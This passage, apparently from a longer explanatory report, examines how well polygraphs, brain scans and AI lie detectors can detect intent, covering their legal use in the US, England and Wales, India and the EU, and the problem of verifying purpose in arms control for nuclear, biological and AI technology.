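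Officials running the project told Defense Daily that their ability to detect signs of malintent was "statistically significant". That is a low bar, because an accuracy of 51% would be statistically significant in 10,000 tests where guessing would be right half the time. Weinberger reports in *Terrorist 'Pre-crime' Detector Field Tested in U.S* (2011) that the department claimed about 70% accuracy in the laboratory. If that rate held for innocent people, an airport with 100,000 passengers a day would wrongly flag about 30,000 of them.

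It is also unclear what the 70% measured. In the tests, the researchers told some people to carry out a "disruptive act" after passing the sensors. These people had the department's permission and no wish to hurt anyone. The sensors may have picked up the excitement of having a secret task. Ormerod questioned whether such role-players resemble terrorists, and noted that even a fingerprint check at immigration raises most travellers' heart rates. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists said he knew of no evidence that malicious intent produces distinct physical signs.

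A field trial could have answered some of these doubts. The department finished the first round in March 2011 at a large venue it wouldn't name in the north-eastern United States. EPIC, an American privacy group, says the department refused to publish the results. The project officially ended that year, but EPIC noticed new contracts connected with it in 2014 and sued for the records. The Department of Homeland Security (2015) replied that it had found 111 relevant pages and would withhold 50 in full. Without published results, there is no good reason to believe that FAST could detect malintent.

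### What brain scans can show about a guilty mind

Criminal courts also have to judge states of mind, which the Model Penal Code, followed by many US states, divides into purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A traveller who is sure there are drugs in a suitcase acts knowingly, while one who carries it despite being aware of a serious risk acts recklessly. The difference can greatly affect the sentence, yet in one study people given descriptions of crimes confused the two about 45% of the time.

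Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, looked for the difference between knowledge and recklessness in fMRI scans of 40 volunteers. In each round, a volunteer saw between one and five suitcases, only one of which held contraband, and decided whether to carry one chosen at random through a checkpoint. The volunteer knew the suitcase held contraband when there was only one, and otherwise knew only the risk that it did. Half of the volunteers learned the chance of a search before they saw the suitcases, and half learned it afterwards.

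The researchers trained a program to tell from a scan whether a volunteer who agreed to carry a suitcase had seen one suitcase or several:

| One suitcase compared with | Correct when volunteers saw the search risk first | Correct when volunteers saw the suitcases first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two | 55% | 32% |
| Three | 80% | 35% |
| Four | 76% | 34% |
| Five | 71% | 32% |

The program did well when the volunteers already knew the chance of a search, except when it had to tell one suitcase from two. That exception matters because a jury would find it difficult to judge a courier who is half sure about the drugs. When the volunteers did not yet know the chance of a search, the program did worse than guessing. Vilares and colleagues suggest that people may wait until they have all the information before they work out the risks, but each group had only 20 people, so this needs testing on a larger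 sample.

The study shows that certainty and uncertainty can look different in the brain under some conditions, but not that a scan can reveal what someone wants to do. The researchers didn't study purpose, the category closest to intent. Everyone in the analysis had already agreed to carry the suitcase, and the program only had to classify how sure they were of its contents. The instructions also described the contents as valuable items and never used the word "contraband", so the volunteers may not have felt they were doing anything wrong.

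Vilares and colleagues warn against using their method in court. They scanned people at the moment of decision, whereas police find a suspect hours or years later, and nobody knows whether a scan could recover an earlier state of mind. The program also learned from examples whose answers the researchers already knew, because they had decided how many suitcases to show. To train a similar program to detect terrorists' intentions, researchers would need scans of people they knew were planning attacks.

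### From an honest answer to future conduct

Even a perfect lie detector could reveal only what a person believes on the day of the test. If Aldrich Ames had no plan to sell secrets when the CIA hired him, no test at that point could have found one. The polygraph examination that led to Edward Lee Howard's dismissal may even have changed the future conduct it was supposed to predict.

Regular testing would help. If employees took a perfect test every five years, and those who became spies did so at random times, the test would catch them after two and a half years on average. That is much better than in the case of Ames, who spied for nearly nine years, but a spy could still do serious damage in two and a half years.

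The National Research Council also asks whether a job applicant's past drug use, or lying about it in a polygraph test, predicts future spying. The two might be connected, since both involve breaking rules and keeping secrets. But an applicant may lie about smoking cannabis at university just to get the job.

Even a strong connection would be of little use for finding spies. Imagine 10,000 applicants, 10 of whom would later become spies if hired. Of the other 9,990, 20% lie about past drug use, and a perfect lie detector catches every lie. The table shows what happens if the future spies are as likely to lie about drugs as everyone else, twice as likely, or certain to:

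| Future spies who lie about drugs | Other applicants who lie about drugs | Chance that someone who lies about drugs would become a spy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 of 10 | 1,998 | 0.1% |
| 4 of 10 | 1,998 | 0.2% |
| 10 of 10 | 1,998 | 0.5% |

In the middle row, an agency that rejected everyone who lied would turn away 1,998 harmless applicants to keep out four spies, and would still hire the other six spies. These errors come from treating a lie about drugs as a sign of future spying, since the lie detector in this example makes no mistakes.

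An agency may have other reasons to turn these applicants away. It may want staff who obey drug laws, or who tell the truth even when it is embarrassing, and a lie in the interview is direct evidence about both. Rejecting people on those grounds doesn't require predicting who will become a spy.

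## Where are lie detectors used, and what does the law allow?

Governments are the main users of lie detectors. US agencies test people who handle secrets, and the probation service in England and Wales tests some released prisoners. Many courts don't accept the results as evidence, and US law bars most private employers from even suggesting a test. These government uses can be reconciled with the legal limits because official programmes mostly use the polygraph to prompt admissions or further enquiries, and officials generally may not treat a failed test as proof.

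### Security clearances in the United States

In July 2006, 24 US federal agencies had polygraph programmes, with about 600 examiners in total, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Use of Polygraph Examinations in the Department of Justice* (2006). The programmes operated under a mix of rules. As late as 2004, Justice Department officials believed that a memorandum from President Lyndon Johnson barred them from requiring the department's lawyers to take a polygraph test. The inspector general found that Johnson had signed the memorandum but had probably never issued it.

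The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive 2* (2020) set common rules for testing people who need access to classified information or hold a sensitive post. Each agency decides whether to use the polygraph at all. If it does, it can choose from three kinds of test:

| Test | What the examiner asks about |
|---|---|
| Counterintelligence scope | Espionage, sabotage, terrorism, leaks of classified information (including to the media), unreported foreign contacts, and deliberate damage to government information or defence systems |
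| Expanded scope | All of the above, plus crime, drugs and lies on security forms |
| Specific issue | One matter that needs resolving, such as a suspected leak |

All these topics concern things a person has done or is doing, not what they plan to do.

Employees must sign a consent form before each session, but refusing without a good reason may lead to a review and the loss of a security clearance. Confirmed use of countermeasures may have the same consequences.

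The written rules limit the effect of a failed test. ClearanceJobs (2018), a news site for people with clearances, explains that guidelines revised in 2017 forbid agencies to deny or revoke a clearance based only on the examiner's reading of the charts. Agencies must also have other significant information, such as an admission. However, the 2020 directive doesn't cover decisions about whether an applicant is suitable for a job, so it offers little protection to someone an agency chooses not to hire.

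Failing a lie detector test can also have consequences short of losing a clearance. According to the Federation of American Scientists, if someone reacts strongly to a question in a Department of Defense test and can't explain why, the examiner may repeat the test until the matter is resolved, and a person who already has a clearance may keep it only on certain conditions.

The best public figures on the benefits of polygraph tests come from a Defense Department study that a journalist obtained. The department gave 43,434 tests in 2011, most of them to screen applicants and staff. Its tests in 2010–11 produced 3,903 admissions of misconduct, ranging from minor security lapses to serious crimes, or at most about one admission for every 11 tests. The study concluded that most of this information would not have come out without the polygraph.

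That may be true, but the number of admissions can't show it. The department would need to know what similar people admit in an equally long and searching interview without the machine, and to separate serious crimes from the minor lapses that almost anyone with a clearance could confess to.

### Nuclear weapons staff

The Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, took several years to change its polygraph programme after the National Research Council criticised polygraph screening. In 2003 the department proposed to keep its existing system, citing the war in Iraq and the fight against terrorism. Most of the public comments were critical, and some laboratory managers worried about morale and recruitment. The department's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) ended the general screening of applicants and staff, but the department kept a polygraph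 programme because Congress had ordered it to have one.

Staff with regular access to the most sensitive secrets, including top secret data on nuclear weapons, now have a counterintelligence evaluation at least every five years, starting with a review of their security file. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the department may add a polygraph test if the review raises concerns about foreign ties, or if the person is going to work with another agency that requires one. It can also test people after a specific incident or at random.

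The questions cover much the same topics as the government's standard counterintelligence test, but the rule, as reprinted on CustomsMobile, bars questions that "probe a covered person's thoughts or beliefs". An examiner may ask a physicist about passing secrets to a foreign government, but not about sympathy for that government. Asking what the physicist plans to do next year would probably break the same rule.

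Under the eCFR's *Limits on use of polygraph examination results*, the department can't punish someone or recommend against giving them access solely because of a failed or inconclusive test. It can retest them and look into their finances and travel. Refusing the test has harsher formal consequences than failing it, even for an innocent scientist who distrusts the polygraph. The department must reject an applicant who refuses, and must cut off a refusing employee's access to the protected information.

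The department keeps random tests mainly to deter people from giving away secrets. Two critics doubted that this would work, and the department dismissed their view because they had offered no support for it. But the department's own support was a remark by the National Research Council that random tests probably deter people better than predictable ones. This is plausible, since an employee who knows the date of a test can prepare for it, but it doesn't measure how many leaks the tests prevent.

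### The Pentagon's search for leakers

Agencies also use the polygraph to find employees who leak information to journalists. In 2012 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told agencies to discuss leaks with employees before each test, as the CIA already did (Aftergood, *Deterring Leaks Through Polygraph Testing*, 2013). In April 2025 the FBI confirmed that it had begun testing employees to find leakers (Michigan Public, *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers*, 2025).

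The Pentagon's recent use of lie detectors has been erratic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's team began tests in 2025 but had to stop them, according to The Spokesman-Review. That October, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported a plan for random tests in Hegseth's office and on the Joint Staff, which advises the country's top military officers. The tests would cover staff with access to classified information. A former senior defence official saw some merit in the plan but called it "scare tactics" and thought its real purpose was to stop people talking to the press.

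The largest known inquiry followed in August 2026, after news reports that the war with Iran was depleting US missile stocks. Investigators tested about 50 military officers and civilians on the Joint Staff. TheWrap's *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* reports that examiners asked whether they had given journalists information without authorisation, including about the munitions shortage. Those tested made up about 3% of the Joint Staff but included some of the country's highest-ranking officers, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did not take a test, according to The New Region's *Top US military officials face lie-detectors in leak hunt* (2026). A retired admiral called the inquiry "unprecedented".

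Two sources told CBS News that nobody failed the polygraphs, according to *Dozens of Joint Staff Members Given Polygraphs in Hunt for Leakers* (Anzalone, 2026). The inquiry therefore doesn't show what the Pentagon would have done if someone had failed.

It is also very weak evidence about whether the leaker was among the 50. If one of them was guilty, the other 49 were innocent. At the imaginary agency's suspicious threshold, which flags 80% of guilty people and 16% of innocent ones, about eight of those 49 innocent people should have failed, and the chance of all 49 passing is less than 1 in 5,000. If the sources are right, the examiners probably used a much more lenient threshold or accepted explanations from people who reacted.

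At the agency's friendly threshold, all the innocent people would probably pass, but the leaker would also pass four times out of five. If someone thought there was a 50% chance that the leaker was among the 50 people tested, learning that everyone passed should lower that estimate only to about 45%.

An inquiry like this has an advantage over ordinary screening because the examiner can ask about a known leak. But the questions can still be ambiguous. An officer who confirmed something a reporter already knew may not be sure whether that counts as giving information. Officials also sometimes leak information to test how the public will react to a policy.

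Earlier Pentagon leak inquiries are not encouraging. Under Caspar Weinberger, defense secretary for most of the 1980s, 25 people took lie detector tests in a leak inquiry (*25 Take Lie Tests as Pentagon Seeks Disclosure Source*). In 1982, a search for the source of a leak from the Defense Resources Board, a group of about 30 senior officials, led to a false accusation against John Tillson, a manager. The Pentagon cleared him only after the reporter who had received the leak assured Weinberger that Tillson wasn't the source.

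The campaign site AntiPolygraph.org claims in *Pentagon Plans Random Polygraphs for Leakers* that there is no documented case of a polygraph solving a federal leak investigation. The site opposes all polygraph testing, and its claim is hard to check because agencies seldom publish how they caught someone. However, an agency with a clear success would have good reason to mention it.

### Released offenders in England and Wales

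In England and Wales, the Offender Management Act 2007 lets the probation service require people released early from prison after serious sexual offences to take regular polygraph tests as a condition of their release. Examiners ask whether they are keeping to their other conditions, which might include staying away from children or not using certain websites. The government tried this in the Midlands from 2009 and extended it to all of England and Wales in January 2014. In 2021 Parliament extended the testing to terrorist offenders.

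Failing a polygraph test doesn't by itself send an offender back to prison. The UK government's *Mandatory polygraph tests factsheet* explains that an offender who fails has to take the test more often. Prosecutors can't use an offender's statements or physical reactions during the test as evidence of a crime. But probation staff can act on an admission by supervising the offender more closely or warning the police, who may then find other evidence.

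A failed test is more likely to be right here than in screening for spies, because breaking a condition of release is far more common than espionage. Suppose half of the offenders have broken a condition and the test is as accurate as the imaginary agency's test at its suspicious threshold. Then 83% of those who fail will have broken a condition, as will 19% of those who pass. Passing would therefore be a poor reason to supervise an offender less.

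In a preliminary study for the government, Wood, Kemshall and colleagues explained that the main outcome of the official evaluation would be the number of "clinically significant disclosures", meaning new information from an offender that leads staff to change the person's supervision, treatment or risk assessment. The evaluation did not try to measure accuracy.

Gannon (2014) describes the full evaluation, which compared 332 sexual offenders who had to take polygraph tests with 303 under ordinary supervision. Researchers telephoned the offenders' supervisors every three months over a period of 21 months:

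| | Polygraph group | Comparison group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Made at least one significant disclosure | 76.5% | 51.2% |
| Average number of disclosures per offender | 2.60 | 1.25 |

The difference is large, and most of the disclosures in the polygraph group were connected with the test session. But that group's disclosures weren't noticeably more serious than those in the comparison group.

Parts of the design could have exaggerated the effect. The researchers matched the two groups instead of assigning people at random, and the supervisors knew who was taking tests. Information also counted only if a supervisor acted on it, so supervisors who put more trust in disclosures made during polygraph tests could have raised the total by acting on them more readily.

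According to The Psychologist's *Revealing info on polygraphs*, the forensic psychologist Jane Wood and colleagues at the University of Kent randomly assigned more than 800 people convicted or suspected of sexual offences to polygraph testing or a comparison group. From two years of police records, they concluded that both voluntary and compulsory tests made people more likely to reveal information about the risk they posed.

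Together, these studies are good evidence that polygraph sessions produce more disclosures than ordinary supervision. They don't show how much the polygraph itself contributes. A session also includes a long, well-prepared interview about the things an offender might hide, and the same interview without a machine, or with a fake one, might produce nearly as many disclosures.

More disclosures do not necessarily mean fewer crimes. Policy@Manchester (2014) criticised the government for concentrating on disclosures and neglecting whether the programme reduced reoffending. No British randomised trial has answered that question. Such a trial would need to be large and careful, because tests that help the police discover more offences could raise recorded reoffending even as the true rate fell.

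The evidence about terrorist offenders is weaker still. The official evaluation covering 2021 to 2023 examined how the programme ran, not whether it prevented attacks. Few people leave prison after terrorist offences, and few of them attack again, so even a good programme might never produce a measurable difference. For domestic abusers, the government planned a trial in which about 300 people would take tests and 300 would not.

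### Why an inaccurate test can still be useful

The English evaluation measured what the National Research Council calls utility, which is separate from accuracy and includes benefits such as admissions, deterrence and public confidence. Someone who confesses because they believe the polygraph will expose them has given the examiner useful information, even if the chart would not have shown a reaction.

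In 2003 the National Research Council found many anecdotes about such benefits but no direct scientific evidence of their size. It still thought they were likely. Even a technique that doesn't work will probably have some utility if people believe that it usually catches liars and that failing has serious consequences. *Polygraph Results Often in Question* (Eggen and Vedantam, 2006) reported that many experts saw this belief as the polygraph's real value.

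A simple calculation shows how deterrence depends on belief. Suppose an employee is tempted to sell a secret. If *G* is what the employee would gain, *C* is what getting caught would cost, and *q* is the chance of getting caught as the employee sees it, then the sale looks like a bad bet when

*q* × *C* > *G*

If the penalty for getting caught is ten times the value of the sale, any *q* above 10% is enough to deter the employee. The formula doesn't include the test's real sensitivity, so even a useless machine could deter this employee if the employee believed it worked, and an accurate one could not without that belief.

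The formula also suggests that the most dangerous people may be the hardest to deter, because they fear the test least. A foreign intelligence service can tell its recruit about the test's weaknesses and train the recruit to pass, which lowers *q*. Each test a spy passes may lower *q* further, as apparently happened with Aldrich Ames.

Fear of the test seems to keep some spies away, such as the four who would have avoided any job that required it. But it may also keep away honest people with rare skills. In 1999 a group of senior scientists and engineers at Sandia, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories, predicted that "national security is likely to decrease" if the Department of Energy introduced polygraph testing, according to a collection of documents from FAS. An agency can't easily count the people in either group, because they don't apply for the jobs.

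Agencies that rely on belief in the polygraph benefit if their staff overestimate its accuracy, but the officials who run security need to know how often it fails. The National Research Council points out that these officials may have to take the test too. If they share the general faith in it, they may relax other precautions, spend too much on polygraphs and too little on other measures, and lose good staff to false alarms. *The Limits of the Polygraph*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a similar argument about new uses of the test outside the courtroom, which it attributes to overconfidence in its accuracy.

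The belief may not last, either. The National Research Council expected evidence of a technique's inaccuracy to eventually undermine its usefulness, and anyone facing a test today can look up that evidence in a few minutes.

### Private employers

In the 1980s, American companies used polygraphs widely to screen job applicants and look for thieves. Witnesses told the Senate that some 400,000 workers a year wrongly failed the tests and suffered consequences such as losing a job. Congress responded with the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting a lie detector test, and from punishing anyone who refuses one. The ban covers voice stress analysers and similar devices as well as polygraphs, so it would probably cover a program that judges honesty from an employee's face.

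Exemptions in the law allow polygraph tests of some job applicants at companies that provide armoured cars, alarms or guards, and at companies that make or distribute controlled drugs. An employer investigating a theft or another specific loss can also ask an employee to take a polygraph if the employee had access to the missing property and the employer reasonably suspects they were involved. The employer must explain the grounds for the suspicion in writing, and can't dismiss the employee because of the result alone.

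A private laboratory that had lost a vial could therefore ask a worker to take a test if it had reason to suspect that worker in particular. It couldn't test all its staff every year to see whether any of them might steal one.

None of this applies to government employers. As the Department of Energy explained in 2006, the federal government can also test contractors' staff in certain kinds of work, including nuclear weapons programmes, intelligence, and jobs that involve top secret information. So the law allows routine polygraph screening of a weapons scientist but not of a shop assistant. The test is no better at finding spies than at finding dishonest cashiers, and is probably worse because spies are rarer, though Congress may have had good reasons to treat national security differently.

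The same law would restrict polygraph tests of researchers at private AI companies, unless they worked on exempt government projects or Congress created a new exemption.

### American courts

American courts have distrusted lie detectors for more than a century. In 1923 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let William Marston testify that his blood pressure test supported a murder defendant named James Frye. The court held that scientific evidence must rest on principles generally accepted in their field. Since 1993, federal judges have weighed several signs of reliability, including a technique's known error rate. This criterion is hard to apply to the polygraph because its critics and supporters disagree about its error rate in real cases.

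The leading Supreme Court case, *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), concerned Edward Scheffer, an airman who had volunteered to help the Air Force with drug investigations. He took a urine test and then a polygraph, in which he denied using drugs since joining the service. The examiner saw no sign of deception, but the urine sample contained methamphetamine. At his trial, Scheffer wanted to use the polygraph result to support his claim that he had not knowingly taken the drug, but a military rule barred all polygraph evidence.

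The Supreme Court upheld the rule by eight votes to one. It found that scientists were deeply divided about the polygraph and that there was "simply no way to know in a particular case" whether an examiner's conclusion was right. But four of the eight justices in the majority doubted that a complete ban was wise. They also found it inconsistent for the government to rely on polygraphs for vital security decisions while telling the Court how inaccurate the tests were.

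The ruling allowed courts to exclude polygraph evidence but didn't require them to, and American courts still differ:

| Approach | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Complete ban | Military courts; federal courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas |
| Allowed only if both sides agree | Criminal cases in California's state courts |
| Judge decides in each case | Federal courts in several other regions, including Texas |
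| Generally allowed if the examiner and test meet set standards | New Mexico's state courts |

Even where judges can admit polygraph results, they usually don't. The Daily Herald describes such evidence as typically inadmissible.

One reason for caution is that defendants can choose which results to reveal. A lawyer can arrange a private test, keep a failed result confidential and hire another examiner. If a guilty client has a 25% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, the chance of passing at least one of four tests is 68%. A jury that heard only about the pass would be badly misled. Requiring both sides to agree before the test largely solves this problem, because neither can hide the result afterwards.

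The polygraph can still affect a criminal case when its results are excluded. Courts will usually admit a voluntary confession that a suspect makes after failing a test, so police have a reason to use the polygraph even when they know that no jury will see the results.

### Consent in India

In India, the main legal question has been whether police can test people against their will. Indian investigators have used the polygraph, brain-wave tests and narcoanalysis, which involves questioning someone who has been given a sedative such as sodium pentothal. In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that nobody may be forced to undergo any of the three.

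The Court relied partly on the constitutional right not to be a witness against oneself. Police may take fingerprints or blood without violating this right, because such samples don't communicate what a person knows. A polygraph also measures the body, but the examiner uses the measurements to learn what is in the suspect's mind. The Court therefore treated the result as a kind of testimony, even if the suspect says nothing. It also found that forced testing violates personal liberty by intruding on mental privacy.

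A suspect can still agree to a test. The Court told investigators to follow guidelines that require the suspect to have access to a lawyer and to give consent before a magistrate. Even then, the result isn't admissible as evidence, because a person who agrees to a test doesn't consciously control the responses. But evidence that the test helps investigators find may be admissible. If a worker took a test voluntarily and it led police to a locker containing the missing vial, a court could consider the vial but not the test chart.

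This compromise gives the police a reason to seek consent, and suspects in custody may agree because they fear that refusing will make them look guilty. A magistrate can check for threats and explain the right to refuse, but can't remove that fear.

In *Amlesh Kumar v. State of Bihar* (2025), a High Court considering a bail application had accepted a police plan to carry out narcoanalysis on all the accused. The Supreme Court overturned that order as inconsistent with *Selvi*. It added that a voluntary test can't be the sole basis for a conviction, and that defendants have no absolute right to demand a test to prove their innocence. A court may still allow one at a suitable stage of the trial if it is satisfied that the consent is genuine.

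### AI polygraphs in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that police, migration, asylum or border authorities use "as polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk. It does not ban them, though other laws may still prohibit their use. A system like iBorderCtrl would be high-risk under the Act. Because the Act covers only AI, it would not apply to an ordinary polygraph that an examiner scores by hand.

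Developers of high-risk systems must assess and reduce risks, use suitable training data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment agreed that year moved the date to 2 December 2027.

The rules have important gaps. Developers of AI polygraphs can generally check their own compliance without an outside assessor. They must register the systems in a database, but the public can't see the entries for police and border systems. Independent scientists could therefore have as much trouble examining the next border lie detector as they had with iBorderCtrl. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security, defence or military purposes, which would include an intelligence agency's tests of its own staff.

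Employers face a stricter rule under the EU's AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. That would rule out a program that looks for fear in an employee's face and treats it as a sign of lying. It is less clear whether the ban covers a program that claims to detect intentions directly, because the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes both emotions and intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions.

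The Act requires police and border systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no minimum. Developers must state their system's accuracy in its instructions. But an officer who reads that a system is 80% accurate can't tell how likely a flagged traveller is to be lying without also knowing what share of travellers lie.

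## Why is intent hard for regulators of dangerous technology to verify?

Many rules about dangerous technology allow or forbid the same object depending on what its owner intends to do with it. An inspector can count centrifuges or take samples from a fermenter, but a peaceful programme and a weapons programme may look the same for years. The people running the programme may hide its purpose, not have decided on it yet, or change it after the inspector leaves.

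### Rules that depend on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, rather than listing forbidden germs. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but not to fill a bomb. The Chemical Weapons Convention follows the same principle. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't forbid countries without nuclear weapons from enriching uranium, as long as they do so for peaceful purposes and accept inspections.

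There are good reasons to base rules on purpose. A ban on anthrax would stop vaccine research, and a fixed list of germs would miss any that scientists created later. But inspectors then have to judge the purpose as well as identify the substance.

Quantity is sometimes a useful clue to intent, since testing a vaccine doesn't require tonnes of anthrax spores. But germs multiply, so a government could keep a small, legitimate stock and grow a large one when it wanted to. After joining the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme, much of it through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

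### Telling military and civilian uses apart

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two features to explain why some technologies are harder to control than others. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) applies their approach to AI.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so analysts couldn't reliably tell them apart in satellite photographs. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

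Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use a technology. Inspecting a more integrated technology can reveal more about both. Inspectors at a drone factory, for example, may learn a great deal about a country's army and exports, while inspectors at a uranium plant learn little about its tanks or car industry.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to an agreement | Warships: agreements are possible if inspections are limited or unnecessary |
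| Hard to tell apart | Uranium enrichment: agreements need intrusive inspections, which countries can often accept | Biotechnology, drones, cyber weapons: agreements are very rare and hard to verify |

Politics also matters, since two governments that both want an agreement may find a way around these obstacles. But the table helps explain why the nuclear treaty has inspectors and the biological treaty doesn't.

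### When inspection reveals too much

In principle, if a country agreed to be watched closely enough, others wouldn't have to believe its promises. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that countries seldom agree to this because monitoring can help an enemy. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

Their model shows how much monitoring an agreement needs. Say that a country has promised not to arm. In any one period, a secret attempt costs *k* and has a chance *λ* of succeeding. Success would leave the country better off by *G* than having no agreement. If the attempt fails, the other side detects it with probability *τ*. Keeping the agreement is worth up to *S*, which the country loses if it is caught or once its new weapons become known. Leaving out a small discount for future gains, the agreement can hold only if

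[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain. With the invented values *λ* = 0.1, *S* = 10, *G* = 50 and *k* = 1, the chance of detection has to be at least one in three. Suppose satellites give a 20% chance of detection, and announced visits to a few sites raise this to 30%. Visits anywhere at short notice would give 60%, but would also reveal the country's air defences. If the country can't accept that risk, no agreement will work, even if it has no wish to cheat, and the other side will have to guess at its intentions.

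In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Underground tests would have required inspections because instruments couldn't always tell them from earthquakes, but inspectors might also spy. As Daley recounts, the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

The trade-off also makes a refusal hard to interpret. A state with nothing to hide may still have a reason to refuse an inspection, just as an innocent person may have a reason to refuse a polygraph. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Other countries remained suspicious, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

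Better instruments don't necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* argues that a new technology makes agreements easier if it lets a country prove exactly what the inspectors collected. An "information barrier", for example, could confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. But a sensor that just detects more will also collect more secrets, which may make a nervous government less willing to let it in.

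### Comparing uranium, germs and AI

Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and enriching it for civilian use takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. About 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The table shows how much of the work of reaching 90%, a typical level for weapons, is complete at each stage. The calculation uses the standard formula for enrichment work and assumes that the plant reuses partly enriched leftovers and discards waste containing 0.3% of the isotope.

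| Enrichment | Typical use | Share of the work completed |
|---:|---|---:|
| 5% | Power stations | 78% |
| 20% | Research reactors | 95% |
| 60% | Few civilian uses | 99% |
| 90% | Nuclear weapons | 100% |

A stock of uranium enriched to 60% is a reason for suspicion, but a government could also be keeping it to bargain with. At least enrichment plants are expensive, fairly rare and separate from the rest of the economy, so inspectors can visit them without learning much about anything else.

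Intent is especially hard to verify in biology. Daley points out that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and may stand in a building full of commercial secrets that inspections could expose. Defensive research can also look like weapons work, because scientists may need to grow a dangerous germ to test whether a vaccine protects against it. Negotiations on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention failed partly because of these problems, though governments also disagreed about biodefence and export controls.

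A large AI training run may be easy to notice even when its purpose is almost impossible to establish from outside. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which outsiders can detect. But the same data centre may serve scientists, businesses, spies and soldiers. To find out what a training run is for, an inspector would have to look closely at the work itself, and might also learn how the company builds its best models and how quickly the country could expand its computing power.

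### What inspectors could and couldn't learn about Iran

For years, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measured how much uranium Iran had and how highly enriched it was. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60% on 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). By the agency's yardstick of about 42 kilograms per bomb, that would be enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

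These measurements couldn't show whether Iran would build a nuclear weapon. American intelligence agencies have tried for decades to find out. In 2007 they judged that Iran had stopped a nuclear weapons programme in 2003, but added that "we do not know whether it currently intends to develop nuclear weapons". In March 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the old programme. Three months later Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

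People who found the stockpile alarming and people who believed Khamenei had not decided to build a bomb could both have been right, because a government may want to be able to build one quickly without having decided to do so. Under a perfect lie detector, Khamenei might have honestly answered "no" when asked whether he intended to build a bomb, but that answer would have offered little reassurance about the following year.

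A second war began on 28 February 2026, and Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reports that by July, US intelligence believed he wanted a nuclear warhead that could fit on a long-range missile. Raw Story's *Trump just turbocharged Iran's nuclear ambitions in a big way* (2026), which credits The New York Times, suggests that President Trump's actions may have made an Iranian bomb more likely. If the assessments of 2025 and 2026 are both correct, Iran's intentions changed in less than a year and a half, possibly because of attacks meant to stop it getting a bomb. The public can't check either assessment because the evidence is secret, and a leader who wants a warhead may not have ordered one.

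Inspectors now also know much less about Iran's uranium. Iran has not let them return to the sites bombed in 2025. On 12 June of that year, it declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect the plant on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In the quarter before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

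Iran's stated reasons for refusing routine inspections resemble Iraq's fears. Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, reports that the government considers such inspections "irrational" while it is under attack. Iran has also pointed to an American offer of rewards for information about its nuclear programme, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle prevents the inspectors from returning. That may be true, but it doesn't address the worry that an inspector's findings could help someone choose the next target. Iran would have reason to refuse whether or not it was building a bomb, so the refusal alone is weak evidence of its plans. But without inspections, there are also no measurements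 of the kind that once made knowing those plans less important.

### The anthrax letters

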